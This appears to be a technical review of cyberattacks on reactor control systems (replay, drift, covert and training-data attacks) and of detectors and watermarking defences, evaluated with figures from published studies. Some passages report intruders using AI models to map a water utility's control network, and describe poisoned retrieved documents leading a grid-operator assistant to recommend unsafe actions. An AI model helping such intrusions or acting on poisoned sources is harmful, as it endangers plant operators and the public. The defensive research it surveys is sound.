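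The rig provides limited evidence because it had only two sensors for four tanks, and the team chose the alarm threshold for illustration. A stricter threshold might have caught the replay or the drift. But the underlying weakness is not in dispute, and Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*, still treat it as an intrinsic vulnerability of detectors that only observe.

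### Could someone know a reactor that well?

Secrecy gives limited protection against convincing false data. Li, Abdel-Khalik and colleagues (2018), in *Development of Defenses against False Data Injection Attacks for Nuclear Power Plants*, point out that most of the know-how for designing and running reactors is in the open literature. Their Purdue University study for Sandia National Laboratories concludes that an attacker with access to a plant's raw data could estimate the missing details from the readings. The attacker could then create false data that passes the plant's usual consistency checks, which typically rest on conservation laws like the heat balance above.

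The study assumes that the attacker has already broken through the firewalls and encryption, which is a large part of the difficulty of an attack. It tested the estimation on a simplified simulation of a large reactor, so it does not show that anyone could do this at a working plant. The study also found that the estimation needed physics, and that a neural network trained on data alone would not predict the reactor's behavior reliably enough over a wide range of conditions.

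False data is easier to make convincing in a microreactor, because a small core behaves more simply and has fewer sensors to falsify. Factory-built units are also nearly identical, so an attacker who learned the model of one would know most of what matters about the rest. However, a design that depends on passive cooling gives an attacker fewer ways to cause damage with a false reading.

Li and colleagues at Purdue add that conventional reliability analysis cannot distinguish deliberately caused accidents from ordinary ones. It can treat two sensors as unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time, but an attacker with access to both would aim to make them do so.

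### Stuxnet and Triton

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by changing how they ran while operators saw values recorded during normal operation. Teixeira and colleagues cite it as an example of a replay attack combined with physical disruption, and infer that its developers knew a good deal about both the equipment and the process. An attacker may not need a model of the process to replay recorded data, but does need one to choose how to disrupt the equipment.

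Stuxnet shows that reactor operators may miss damage in progress if their display is false, and that keeping a plant off the internet may not prevent an attack, since the Natanz plant was not connected. The same method would not necessarily damage a reactor core, because a separate protection system would still trip the reactor if it received true measurements. But if the control and protection systems share a sensor, falsifying its signal before it branches to the two systems would remove that protection.

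In the 2017 Triton intrusion, intruders installed malware on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers do the same job as a reactor's protection system, and the malware could change their programs. The controllers detected an internal fault and shut the plant down, and investigators then discovered the intrusion.

Triton did not cause an explosion or a release, the safety controllers failed in the safe direction, and the attackers' final aim is uncertain. But the attack shows that designers cannot assume attackers will leave safety equipment alone, and that a safety system is not separate if someone can reprogram it over a network. The Saudi plant has little in common with older reactors that use analogue protection circuits, but more with new designs that use digital protection systems. The one-way links and unconnected trip circuits described earlier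 therefore matter more for the new designs.

### What a learning controller adds

Unlike a conventional controller, which follows a formula that an engineer can read, a learned controller calculates its commands u = π(y; θ) from live sensor readings y and thousands or millions of parameters θ set in training. An attacker can falsify y, alter θ directly, or corrupt the training data. *Cyber-resilience of machine learning-based digital twins for reactor autonomous control systems* (Yockey, 2023), a thesis at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tests all three attacks on simulated pressurized-water reactors.

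*Cyber Risk Assessment of Traditional and Automated Machine Learning* (Yockey, 2023) compared two ways of building such a system. Engineers chose and tuned the models in one design, and software did so in the other. Each design had one model that monitored the plant through 70 variables and two that monitored the steam generators. The test rig combined a reactor simulator with a real industrial controller.

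The automated design coped better with false live data but was vulnerable to tampering with its training database. The conventional design had the opposite strengths. Yockey judged the overall risk to be equal and manageable with proper safeguards, but the abstract gives no figures for either design. For a fleet of small reactors, corrupted training data would probably be the more serious weakness because it could reach every unit the developer ships, while false live data affect one site for as long as the intruder has access.

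Altered controller parameters are also harder to notice from the readings, because the controller still receives true measurements. The residual can stay small while the commands are wrong, so the defender has to check the commands or verify that the model is the one the developer approved.

Training data for reactor controllers such as NAMAC come largely from simulators, because accidents are rare and too dangerous to cause deliberately. An attacker might tamper with the simulator instead of the database. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes fast16, malware with core components from 2005. It silently distorted the results engineers got from simulation software for certain nuclear-weapons calculations and left everything else unchanged. No one has reported such an attack on a reactor controller's training.

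Attackers can manipulate language-model assistants by altering the documents they retrieve. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how advanced AI changes the risks to infrastructure, gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that retrieves manuals and notes for grid operators. Someone alters one of its sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe action to an operator who is short of time. The same could happen with an assistant in a reactor control room, even if all the sensors were working and free of tampering.

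### How much skill does an attack take in 2026?

To carry out the attacks in the table above, an intruder has to get into the control network and then know what to do to the plant. Help Net Security reports that knowledge of the plant is the rarer skill, drawing on a review by the security company Kaspersky of about forty industrial incidents in the second quarter of 2026. In one incident, intruders at an Israeli food producer forced refrigeration valves open and destroyed the compressors, which required an understanding of refrigeration. Other attackers wrote malware for Israeli water plants that spread successfully, but its sabotage code was unfinished and contained errors.

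Some groups are working to acquire this knowledge. According to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026), the security company Dragos found that several state-aligned groups spent 2025 mapping control loops. They collected configuration and alarm files to learn how commands lead to physical effects.

AI has made the first part easier. Between December 2025 and February 2026, intruders used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports that the intruders seemed to have no experience with industrial controls. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes how Claude, on its own, identified one system as a gateway to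 the water equipment. The intruders failed to enter the control system. The security firm Dragos found that AI made known techniques much faster to use, but it found no new techniques for attacking industrial controls.

In August 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies warned of AI-generated malware aimed at a common series of industrial controllers in the energy, water and farming industries. Their advisory, quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*, said that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required". *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports on tests in which Claude helped develop attack strategies against such controllers.

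The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses simulated attacks to track how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. One simulation, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it. By May, the model had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The Decoder reports that the earlier failures occurred in the ordinary computer-network steps, not at the control system, and that the tests had no active defenders. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months as of February, and two later models exceeded that trend.

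None of these reports describes an AI system that built a covert attack or kept a residual below its threshold. The lower barrier to entry matters most for replay attacks, which need access and recorded data but no model of the plant. Slow drift and covert attacks still require knowledge of the particular reactor. Designing a controller on the assumption that this knowledge will stay rare would be unwise, because much reactor physics is public and missing details can be estimated from data.

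## How does a controller notice a false reading?

The simplest check on a sensor is another sensor that measures the same thing. If there is no second sensor, or an intruder may control both, the controller must compare the reading with a prediction and decide how large a difference is too large. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this on data from the PUR-1 research reactor, a sodium test loop and a plant simulator. The best detectors caught most of the false data. Telling an attack from a broken sensor is harder, and so is keeping false alarms rare enough that people still respond to them.

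### Voting among channels

Reactors measure their most important quantities through several channels, each with its own detector, cables and electronics. A protection system with three channels commonly trips the reactor when any two cross the limit, so one false reading can neither cause a trip nor prevent one. A control system needs a single value, so it may use the middle reading and flag any channel that differs too much from it. If the channels show 100, 101 and 92 per cent power, the controller uses 100 and flags the third.

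Voting among three sensor channels works well when their faults are independent. If each channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong at a given moment, the chance that two are wrong together is about 3 × 0.001², or 3 in a million, because three channels form three pairs. But channels may share a power supply, a software version or a calibration mistake. If 5 per cent of faults have a shared cause that affects all three channels, the chance of such a fault is 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. Shared causes then account for more than nine in ten voting failures, and adding a fourth identical channel would hardly help.

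An intruder can also be a shared cause of false readings. With readings of 92, 92 and 100, the controller rejects the third channel, even if it is the only true one. An intruder therefore has to alter two channels, or gain access to one network device that carries both, to outvote the true channel. Designers can make this harder by measuring the same quantity in different ways, such as calculating power both from neutron detectors and from the heat the coolant carries away, if a small core has room for the extra instruments.

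### Jumps and drifts

When the controller has a model of the plant, it can test the residual, the gap between the reading and the model's prediction. The chi-squared test sets the alarm threshold according to the normal noise. For several sensors, it combines the residuals into one number,

g(k) = r(k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ r(k)

where the matrix Σ describes how much the residuals usually vary, separately and together. For one sensor, this is simply (r/σ)², where σ is the standard deviation of the residual. If the noise follows a bell curve, g follows a known distribution, and the designer can look up the threshold for any false-alarm rate. With one sensor, g exceeds 6.63 in 1 per cent of normal checks.

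For a thermometer with σ = 0.5 °C, that threshold corresponds to a residual of 1.29 °C. If the residual suddenly shifts by 2 °C, the test has a 92 per cent chance of raising an alarm at the first check. If it shifts by only 0.5 °C, the test raises an alarm in fewer than 6 per cent of checks, because it evaluates each residual separately, without accounting for the errors all being in the same direction.

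The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small errors over time:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + r(k)/σ − c)

The test raises an alarm when the running sum S exceeds a limit h. Subtracting the allowance c at every step keeps ordinary noise from building up. A second sum, with the sign of r reversed, detects readings that are too low. According to standard tables, with c = 0.5 and h = 5, the test catches the steady 0.5 °C shift after about 10 checks on average, and the two sums together give one false alarm in about 465 checks. The chi-squared test above needs about 17 checks to catch the same shift and gives one false alarm every 100 checks. However, it catches the 2 °C jump slightly faster, so it is sensible for a plant to run both tests.

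Raising the alarm threshold h makes false alarms rarer but slows detection. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) gives figures for a relative of CUSUM on data from a water-treatment testbed. As the average interval between false alarms more than tripled, from 540 to 1,982 time steps, the average detection delay rose by 29 per cent, from 18.7 to 24.1 steps.

An attacker can still stay below the allowance. In the thermometer example, a residual that averages less than 0.25 °C never builds up in the sum, and a model that keeps correcting itself towards the readings may hold the residual there during a slow drift. Replays are a different problem because recorded readings contain genuine sensor noise. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2009 proof by Mo and Sinopoli that, for linear systems, a chi-squared test may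 in the long run raise alarms no more often during a replay than without one. The paper adds that most such methods assume a linear plant in steady operation, which does not describe a reactor that follows demand.

### Learning what normal looks like

A neural network can replace the linear model. Dahm and colleagues at Purdue University trained theirs only on normal operation, which is why they call the method "one-class". Normal data are plentiful, and such a detector does not need examples of the attacks it should catch.

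The team used recordings of PUR-1 made between August 2022 and June 2023. It chose a recurrent network, which retains information from one second to the next, and trained it on 120,000 seconds of data. The network predicts the neutron count five seconds ahead from the last 30 seconds of eight signals: the neutron count, its rate of change, the positions of the three control rods, and three indicators of whether each rod is moving in, moving out or still.

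The simulated attack makes a reactor at high power appear to have shut down by inserting 70 seconds of neutron data from real shutdowns into recordings of steady operation. The first version falsified only the neutron count, the second also falsified its rate of change, and the third falsified the rod positions as well. All three left the movement indicators unaltered, so they showed no rod moving while the neutron count collapsed.

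The detector averages the residual over the last 5 seconds and over the last 60, and raises an alarm if either average passes its threshold. The short window catches large, sudden errors, and the long one catches smaller errors that last. The team reports that this method is over 93 per cent accurate on each attack and raises false alarms in less than 1 per cent of normal seconds.

Accuracy is the share of all seconds that the detector labels correctly. Recall, the share of attacked seconds that it caught, was lower, at about 81 per cent. The detector missed seconds at the start of each attack, before the false neutron count began to fall, but it then caught every false shutdown. Judging from the published figures, about a third of the seconds in these recordings were under attack, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 66 per cent accurate. The team's first method, a plain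 threshold without averaging, was between 66 and 77 per cent accurate, so its worst setting was no better than that.

The result also depends on the movement indicators. If an intruder had copied them from the same shutdown, all eight signals would have matched a real shutdown, which the network predicts well. A better network cannot by itself solve the problem of consistent false data.

### Rebuilding the signals

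In *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025) point out another weakness of the one-class method. It checks the prediction of a single critical signal, which may be the attacker's target. They instead used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a stretch of data into a few numbers and then rebuilds the original from them. After training on normal data, it rebuilds normal patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the difference between the original and the rebuilt data serves as a residual for all the signals at once.

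Their attack is the reverse of the false shutdown. Someone presses the trip button and the reactor shuts down, but the screen still shows steady power. The team took 20 seconds of earlier readings and repeated them five times. Different versions of the attack replayed from one to six signals. The third version replaced all three of the neutron channels in the data set, so a vote among those channels would have shown no disagreement. The three rod movement indicators again gave true readings.

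The team first trained the autoencoder on recordings of 47 full operating cycles, each about an hour and a half long. This did not prepare it for the rapid changes during a trip, so they trained it further on recordings of real trips. The table shows the share of seconds it labelled correctly at three alarm thresholds.

| Alarm threshold | Normal operation | One signal replayed | Six signals replayed |
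|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 65% | 77% | 77% |
| 0.15 | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 86% | 98% |

The replay filled about 100 of the 800 seconds in each attack recording, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right about 88 per cent of the time. At the highest threshold, the autoencoder did no better than that when only one signal was false. Replays of several signals were easier to catch, probably because each false signal adds to the total error. At the middle threshold, the autoencoder worked well but still flagged about 3 per cent of normal seconds. A plant would have to choose the threshold using only normal data, since it would have no recordings of real attacks.

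### Detectors trained on attacks

The alternative is to train a detector on labelled examples of each kind of event. Dahm, Vasili and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization*, did this with 67 process signals from PUR-1 and 11 measurements of network traffic. The events combined a trip button that does not work, false data on up to three signals, and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic. They flooded the network using standard testing tools, raising traffic from about 30 packets a second to 870 and then to 24,000. They created the trip button failure and the false readings by editing recorded data.

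Three random forests perform separate tasks. The first uses process data to classify the plant's state as normal or abnormal. The second checks the network data for a traffic flood. If the first finds an abnormal state, the third classifies the cause as false data or something else.

The results were almost perfect on events like those in training. The first stage missed 6 of 1,252 abnormal samples and raised no false alarms in 37,560 normal ones, and the other two stages made no mistakes. However, the test was fairly easy. The team imitated the dead trip button by changing its signal every 20 seconds, and each sample covered 20 seconds, so the same telltale change appeared throughout the abnormal data.

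The team then tried a combination missing from the training data: false readings on two other neutron channels during a flood. The first stage missed 361 of 1,540 abnormal samples, while the second still made no errors. The third stage failed, labelling every sample as a false data injection, although only 1,541 contained false data and 5,981 did not. A controller that relied on that label would have attributed every problem to an attacker.

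The highest accuracy reported for a simulated plant has the same limitation. *Wavy-attention network for real-time cyber-attack detection* (Ayodeji, Di Buono and colleagues, 2024) uses Asherah, a simulator from an International Atomic Energy Agency project. Although the paper is about small modular reactors, Asherah simulates a large pressurized-water reactor that produces 2,700 megawatts of heat. The network compares readings at increasingly long intervals and gives more weight to the moments that matter most for its decision.

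The team simulated three attacks. One distorted the frequency of the pressure signal, one repeated recorded readings of the coolant level, and one interrupted the coolant temperature signal so that default values would replace it. The network identified the state of the plant correctly in 99 per cent of cases, compared with 77 to 91 per cent for three more common types of network. But each attack always affected the same sensor, so a network could succeed by learning which sensor behaved oddly, without learning what distinguishes the attacks. The team also trained and tested the network on the same three attacks. Given the result on PUR-1, its 99 per cent accuracy is little evidence that it would recognize a fourth kind of attack.

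### A month of data from a sodium loop

The Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop (METL) at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States pumps hot liquid sodium through vessels and pipes like those of a sodium-cooled reactor, but contains no nuclear fuel. In *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded 214 of its sensors and setpoints for 30 days. They altered copies of the recordings instead of attacking the loop, so they had the true readings for comparison.

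The team tested four detectors on 15 attack scenarios at five strengths, for a total of 300 experiments. Parts of the paper refer to 12 scenarios instead of 15. The scenarios included replays, drifting sensors, delayed signals and valves that seemed to open and close by themselves. The paper reports the results as area under the curve (AUC).

A detector gives each stretch of data a score for how suspicious it is. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. A curve can show this tradeoff by plotting the share of attacks caught against the share of normal data flagged at every threshold. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of normal data. It is 1 if the detector scores every attack above all the normal data, and 0.5 if the detector is guessing.

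| Detector | What it looks for | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Change-point detection | Shifts in the statistics of each signal, partly by CUSUM | 0.785 |
| Recurrent network | Large errors in a learned model of each sensor | 0.636 |
| Dependency analysis | Pairs of sensors that no longer move together | 0.621 |
| Autoencoder | Data that it rebuilds badly | 0.580 |

The oldest statistical methods did best overall, and the autoencoder was not much better than guessing. This is consistent with the good result on PUR-1, because METL's data arrived mostly once a minute instead of once a second, and the autoencoder had to cover many more signals. The recurrent network did better on replays, which preserve the statistics that change-point detection relies on.

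The type of attack mattered as much as the detector. Detection reached a mean AUC of 0.903 for readings that broke the laws of heat and flow, 0.812 for temperature spikes, and 0.643 for replays. The hardest scenario to detect, at 0.592, gradually made readings less precise and added noise, much as an ageing sensor would. The paper describes a coordinated attack on several sites as the easiest to detect, but the AUC for that attack was 0.739, lower than for temperature spikes or readings that broke physical laws.

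Some of the attacks were too weak for any detector to find. At the lowest strength, a delay lasted 0.3 seconds in data spaced 30 seconds apart, and a temperature spike was at most 0.1 °C. Full-strength attacks were a hundred times stronger, but strength made little difference to detection in most scenarios, and in some the stronger attacks were harder to detect. Blakely and colleagues conclude that designers should choose detectors by the type of attack rather than its strength. A more cautious reading is that the detectors barely responded to many of these attacks at any strength.

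### Why the scores cannot be ranked

The Asherah network's accuracy of 99 per cent, the one-class method's 93 per cent and change-point detection's AUC of 0.785 do not show which method is best. Accuracy depends on the chosen threshold and on how much of the test data is normal, whereas AUC depends on neither. The table compares the reported scores with those of a detector that never raises an alarm.

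| Test | Attacks in training data? | Reported score | Score with no alarms at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUR-1, false shutdown | No | 93% accuracy | 66% |
| PUR-1, replay during a trip, middle threshold | No | 96–98% accuracy | About 88% |
| PUR-1, known events, first stage | Yes | Over 99.9% accuracy | About 97% |
| Asherah | Yes | 99% accuracy | Depends on the share of normal data |
| METL, change-point detection | No | AUC of 0.785 | 0.5 |

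The attacks also differ, and a neutron count that collapses within seconds is much easier to notice than a sensor that slowly loses precision. Only a comparison on the same plant data, with the same attacks and the same false-alarm rate, would show which detector is best. The Asherah study made this comparison for four types of network. The METL study made it for its own four detectors but did not fix a false-alarm rate.

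### Attack, fault or ordinary transient?

A large residual may mean an attack, a broken sensor, or a manoeuvre that was rare in the model's training data. The one-class study tested its detector on nine rapid power changes and eleven real trips, and the detector flagged less than 1 per cent of the seconds in those events. The network had been trained on a year of similar operation. A new reactor has no such history, so its first detector would have to be trained on data from a simulator or another unit.

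To separate attacks from faults, Dahm and colleagues wrote rules based on the physics and equipment of PUR-1:

- A rod's reported position should change only when its movement indicator shows motion in the same direction.
- The reported rate of change should match the rate calculated from successive neutron counts.
- The rate should not vary strongly over ten seconds in which no rod moves.

The system classifies an event as a false data injection if the readings break a rule for two seconds in a row. The rule they break also indicates which signals are false. When only the neutron count was false, all the flagged data points broke the second rule. When the rod positions were false too, 94 per cent of the flagged points broke the first rule. In normal operation, less than 1 per cent of points broke any rule.

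Dahm and colleagues argue that an equipment fault could not break a rule twice in a row. This seems too strong, because a rod position sensor that sticks while the rod moves would break the first rule for as long as the movement lasts. The test data contained attacks, rapid power changes and trips, but no broken sensors. The experiment therefore shows that the rules can be used to distinguish attacks from normal operation, but not whether they can be used to distinguish attacks from faults. The team lists drifting sensors as future work.

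Explanation methods address a narrower problem, which is finding the signals responsible for an alarm. Both Purdue studies adapted SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are signals and the result is the residual. The share of signal j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ]

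The sum covers every group S of signals other than j, and p is the number of signals. The term f(S) is the residual when the signals in S keep their actual readings and the others take a baseline value. The formula measures how much signal j adds to the residual, averaged over all possible orders of adding the signals.

Suppose there are two signals, and the residual is 0.05 when both are at baseline, 0.35 when only the neutron count is set to its actual value, 0.10 when only the rod position is, and 0.45 when both are. The neutron count adds 0.30 if it is set first and 0.35 if it is set second, so its share is the average, 0.325. The rod position adds 0.05 or 0.10, so its share is 0.075. The shares add up to the whole increase of 0.40, most of which is attributed to the neutron count.

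Treating each reading separately would give 90 players for nine signals over ten seconds, and more than 10²⁷ possible groups of players, so the Purdue teams combined readings into short windows. They also replaced the usual baseline, a signal's long-term average, because a reactor at full power does not normally jump to its average power. The one-class study used the current power with no rods moving as its baseline, and the replay study used the expected course of a trip.

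The meaning of a signal's share depends on this choice of baseline. In the one-class study, the false signals had negative shares because they matched the false neutron count and so reduced the error. In the replay study, false signals had positive shares because they differed from the expected trip. An operator who did not know the baseline could therefore mix up the false and true signals.

With the right baseline, Vasili and colleagues' method identified the correct signals in all six replays and marked at least 95 per cent of the false stretch in each. A pattern took about ten seconds to emerge, and the marking continued for about ten seconds after the replay ended. The shares also repeated with the replayed data, which the team takes as the sign of a replay. But the method needs information about whether a trip is under way and how the signals should respond to it. The team also says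 it did not aim to distinguish replays from sensor faults in depth.

Without such a step, an autoencoder's errors don't reliably identify the source. Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025) explain in *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* that the network learns how all the sensors vary together, so a large error in one can spread to the others. They added two sets of weights, one to highlight unusual sensors and one to highlight unusual moments, and tested the method on data from four radiation monitors at PUR-1. They report that it located drifts, spikes and overlapping faults. The method shows only which readings are unusual, so an operator would still have to find out why.

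### What a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means

Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate produces many false alarms, because a reactor's detector runs continuously. For example, a detector that checks once a second makes 86,400 checks a day and would raise 864 false alarms.

Real attacks would be extremely rare by comparison. Suppose that one check in 100,000 takes place during an attack, which amounts to about five minutes of attack a year, and that the detector catches 93 per cent of those checks. The chance that any single alarm is real is then

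(0.93 × 0.00001) / (0.93 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0009

or about 0.09 per cent. More than a thousand alarms would be false for each one that was real. With the one-class study's actual recall of 81 per cent and false-alarm rate of 0.8 per cent, the chance is still only about 0.1 per cent. A controller that tripped the reactor at every alarm would never keep it running.

The remote monitoring described earlier makes this worse. One person monitoring 20 reactors would receive more than 17,000 false alarms a day, and with 100 reactors they would receive one every second.

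False alarms tend to come in clusters, because successive checks share most of their data. If each cluster lasted a minute, 864 alarms a day would amount to about 14 separate events. That is manageable for one reactor with a crew, but not for a fleet with one monitor. The controller could also wait until an alarm persists or a second, different detector triggers. Waiting delays the response, and a second detector helps only if it does not fail for the same reasons as the first.

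Under these assumptions, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 107,000, or less than one false alarm a day, before an alarm was as likely to be real as false. A high AUC does not guarantee this, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no plant could use, and does not account for how rare attacks are. Blakely and colleagues suggest that an AUC of 0.90 to 0.95 would support autonomous defensive action. That may be reasonable for harmless actions, such as recording more data, but not for actions that interrupt the power supply.

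None of the Purdue tests was long enough to demonstrate such a low rate. The one-class study kept 40,000 seconds of normal operation for testing, about 11 hours. Even if the detector had raised no false alarms and the checks had been independent, the test would have shown with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate was below about 1 in 13,000. Demonstrating 1 in 107,000 would take almost four days of data with no false alarms, and considerably more to cover startups, changes in demand and ageing sensors. A power reactor could collect that much within its first months. PUR-1 would need longer, since it usually runs for only an hour or two at a time.

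## Can hidden signals expose an attacker who knows the plant?

Most of the detectors described so far compare readings with a model of the plant's normal behaviour. An attacker who has the same model can test false data against it in advance and send only what passes. A more accurate model doesn't help if the attacker can obtain it too. Li and colleagues at Purdue expected this kind of detector to fail against an attacker who has the sensor data and the physics models, unless the defender keeps the details of the check secret. Several research groups have therefore added a secret to the plant or its data, one that nobody can work out from the physics.

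### Why a replay fades into the background

When a replay starts, the recorded readings may not match the controller's current estimate, so the residual may jump. But the controller keeps correcting its estimate towards the readings, and within a short time it is following the recording. Whether the mismatch disappears depends on the matrix

M = (A + B·L)(I − K·C)

where L turns the estimated state into a command and K sets how strongly each residual corrects the estimate. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) sets out the two cases. If M is unstable, the mismatch grows and the chi-squared test soon raises an alarm. If M is stable, the mismatch shrinks at every step and the test becomes useless. With a single state and M = 0.9, for example, a mismatch of 2 °C falls to 0.7 °C after 10 steps and to less than 0.1 °C after 30.

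### A secret in the commands

Mo and Sinopoli's remedy is the physical watermark, a small random signal that the controller adds to its best command u*:

u(k) = u*(k) + Δu(k)

The plant responds to the extra signal, so the true readings contain a faint echo of it. The controller knows Δu and includes the echo in its predictions. A recording contains the echo of an old watermark instead of the current one. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, compare the watermark to a nonce, a random number that one computer sends another to check that the reply is fresh.

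To find a missing echo, the controller can add up the chi-squared statistic from the previous section over the last N checks:

g(k) = Σ (r(t)/σ)², for t = k − N + 1 to k

In normal operation, each term averages 1. During a replay, the residual is the noise plus the old echo in the recording, minus the new echo that the recording lacks. If each echo has standard deviation s, each term then averages 1 + 2s²/σ².

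The table applies this to the thermometer from the previous section, with σ = 0.5 °C. Its figures hold if the true temperature also normally varies by 0.5 °C, each echo fades before the next check, and the threshold gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of 100-check windows.

| Size of echo, s | Average term during a replay | Chance of an alarm in 100 checks | Increase in squared temperature error |
|---|---|---|---|
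| None | 1 | 1% | 0% |
| 0.1 °C | 1.08 | 4% | 4% |
| 0.25 °C | 1.5 | 74% | 25% |
| 0.5 °C | 3 | Over 99.9% | 100% |

A watermark that barely degrades control detects almost no replays. *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) derives the same trade-off for linear plants in general. The loss of control quality and the guaranteed minimum trace that a replay leaves both rise in proportion to the watermark's variance. False alarms also limit the method. With one check a second, the threshold in the table would give a false alarm about every 2.8 hours. If the operator allowed only one false alarm a day, the 0.25 °C echo would expose about half of replays in the first 100 seconds instead of three-quarters.

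Designers can choose a watermark that improves detection for the same control cost. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, calculated the signal that shifts the test statistic most within a fixed limit on the extra control cost. Weerakkody and colleagues simulated a four-tank process like the one Teixeira's team used, and the watermarks they examined raised the control cost by 10 to 100 per cent.

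They list trials on vehicles and an industrial control testbed, but a reactor has its own difficulties. The rod or drum motors would have to make small random movements constantly, which adds wear. The watermark's effect would appear quickly in the neutron count but slowly in the temperatures. The watermark must also be small enough to keep the plant near its operating point, because the calculations assume the plant responds linearly. Dahm and colleagues add that such methods may require changes to the reactor's process data.

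An inaccurate model affects a watermark test less than an ordinary residual test, because the controller can check whether the readings rise and fall with the watermark instead of measuring the whole residual. If the model's estimate of a rod's effect is off by 10 per cent, the readings still follow the watermark closely.

### Does it catch an attacker with a perfect model?

Physical watermarks catch an attacker who knows the plant completely only if the attacker replaces the readings without knowing the current commands. Even an accurate simulation of the plant cannot reproduce the effect of a random signal in the commands that the attacker has not seen. Supporters of active defences sometimes make the claim without this condition.

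Weerakkody and colleagues point out that an attacker who can read the commands can break the defence completely by feeding them into a copy of the model, which gives false readings with the correct echo. At least some commands must therefore be kept secret on their way to the motors, for example by encryption.

Keeping the watermark secret doesn't help against a covert attack. The attacker doesn't need to know the watermark, because they subtract only the effect of their own disturbance and leave the watermark's echo in the readings. Secrecy also doesn't help against zero-dynamics attacks, or against false data whose effect on the residual doesn't depend on the controller's commands. *An Online Approach to Cyberattack Detection and Localization in Smart Grid* (2021) notes that no test can detect a covert attack on a linear system if the attacker controls every sensor and has a full model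 of the system.

Results differ on whether watermarking detects attackers who start without a model of the plant and learn one by eavesdropping. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* finds that the original watermark fails against them, while Weerakkody and colleagues cite later designs that detect some of them. The results depend on the attack strategy and the type of watermark, so a claim that watermarking catches informed attackers needs to specify both.

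Weerakkody and colleagues propose a "moving target" defense against a stronger attacker, who may know the plant model and see and change every command and reading. The defender attaches an extra device to the plant, such as a circuit that responds to part of the plant's state and whose resistances keep changing in a secret sequence. The device sends its own readings, which only someone who knows the sequence can predict.

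The team tested this on the simulated tanks, with an alarm threshold set for one false alarm in 10 million checks. The attacker added a constant voltage to the pump commands and tried to subtract its effect from all the readings. An attacker who knew the secret sequence could move the water levels considerably without detection, but one who knew only its statistical properties was detected when the added voltage was 0.2 volts. The attacker did not try to work out the sequence from the readings, although the team expects this would help only slightly when the device changes at every step. To use this method, a reactor would need new hardware and more sensors, which a small core has little room for.

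### Covert cognizance

Purdue's method, covert cognizance, keeps its secret in the sensor data rather than in the plant. It relies on the tendency of sensor readings to move together in a few patterns, with the rest mostly noise. Li and colleagues examined this in nine simulated runs of a pressurized-water reactor, using five quantities such as power and steam generator level. Five or six patterns were enough to reproduce the results to within 1 per cent of their normal values, but reducing the error to 0.1 per cent required more patterns. They suggested that defenders could build signatures from the weak patterns below the noise level.

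Sundaram, Abdel-Khalik and Roberson (2022) call this region the "noise-dominated null space" in *Data recovery via covert cognizance for unattended operational resilience*. For example, if two thermometers are in the same pipe, their average gives the coolant temperature and their difference contains only noise. A program can add a tiny amount to one reading and subtract the same amount from the other. A controller that uses the average still receives the same value, which is why the method is meant to leave operation undisturbed.

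Suppose that the program changes the difference by h·c(k), where c(k) is a secret sequence of +1 and −1. A receiver who knows the sequence multiplies each difference d(k) by c(k) and averages:

(1/N) Σ c(k)·d(k) ≈ h

The random error of this average is the noise divided by √N. If the noise is 0.1 °C and h is 0.01 °C, 2,500 readings reduce the error to 0.002 °C, a fifth of the hidden signal. At one reading a second, that takes 42 minutes. A larger signal would be quicker to detect but easier for an intruder to notice.

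A fixed mark hidden in the difference between two thermometers' readings would miss an intruder who lowered both by 15 °C, because the difference would stay the same. Covert cognizance instead hides information about the plant's past behaviour. If the visible readings show 280 °C for a period when the hidden record shows 295 °C, someone has changed one of them. This works only if the program writes the record before the intruder alters the data, because otherwise it will record the false value.

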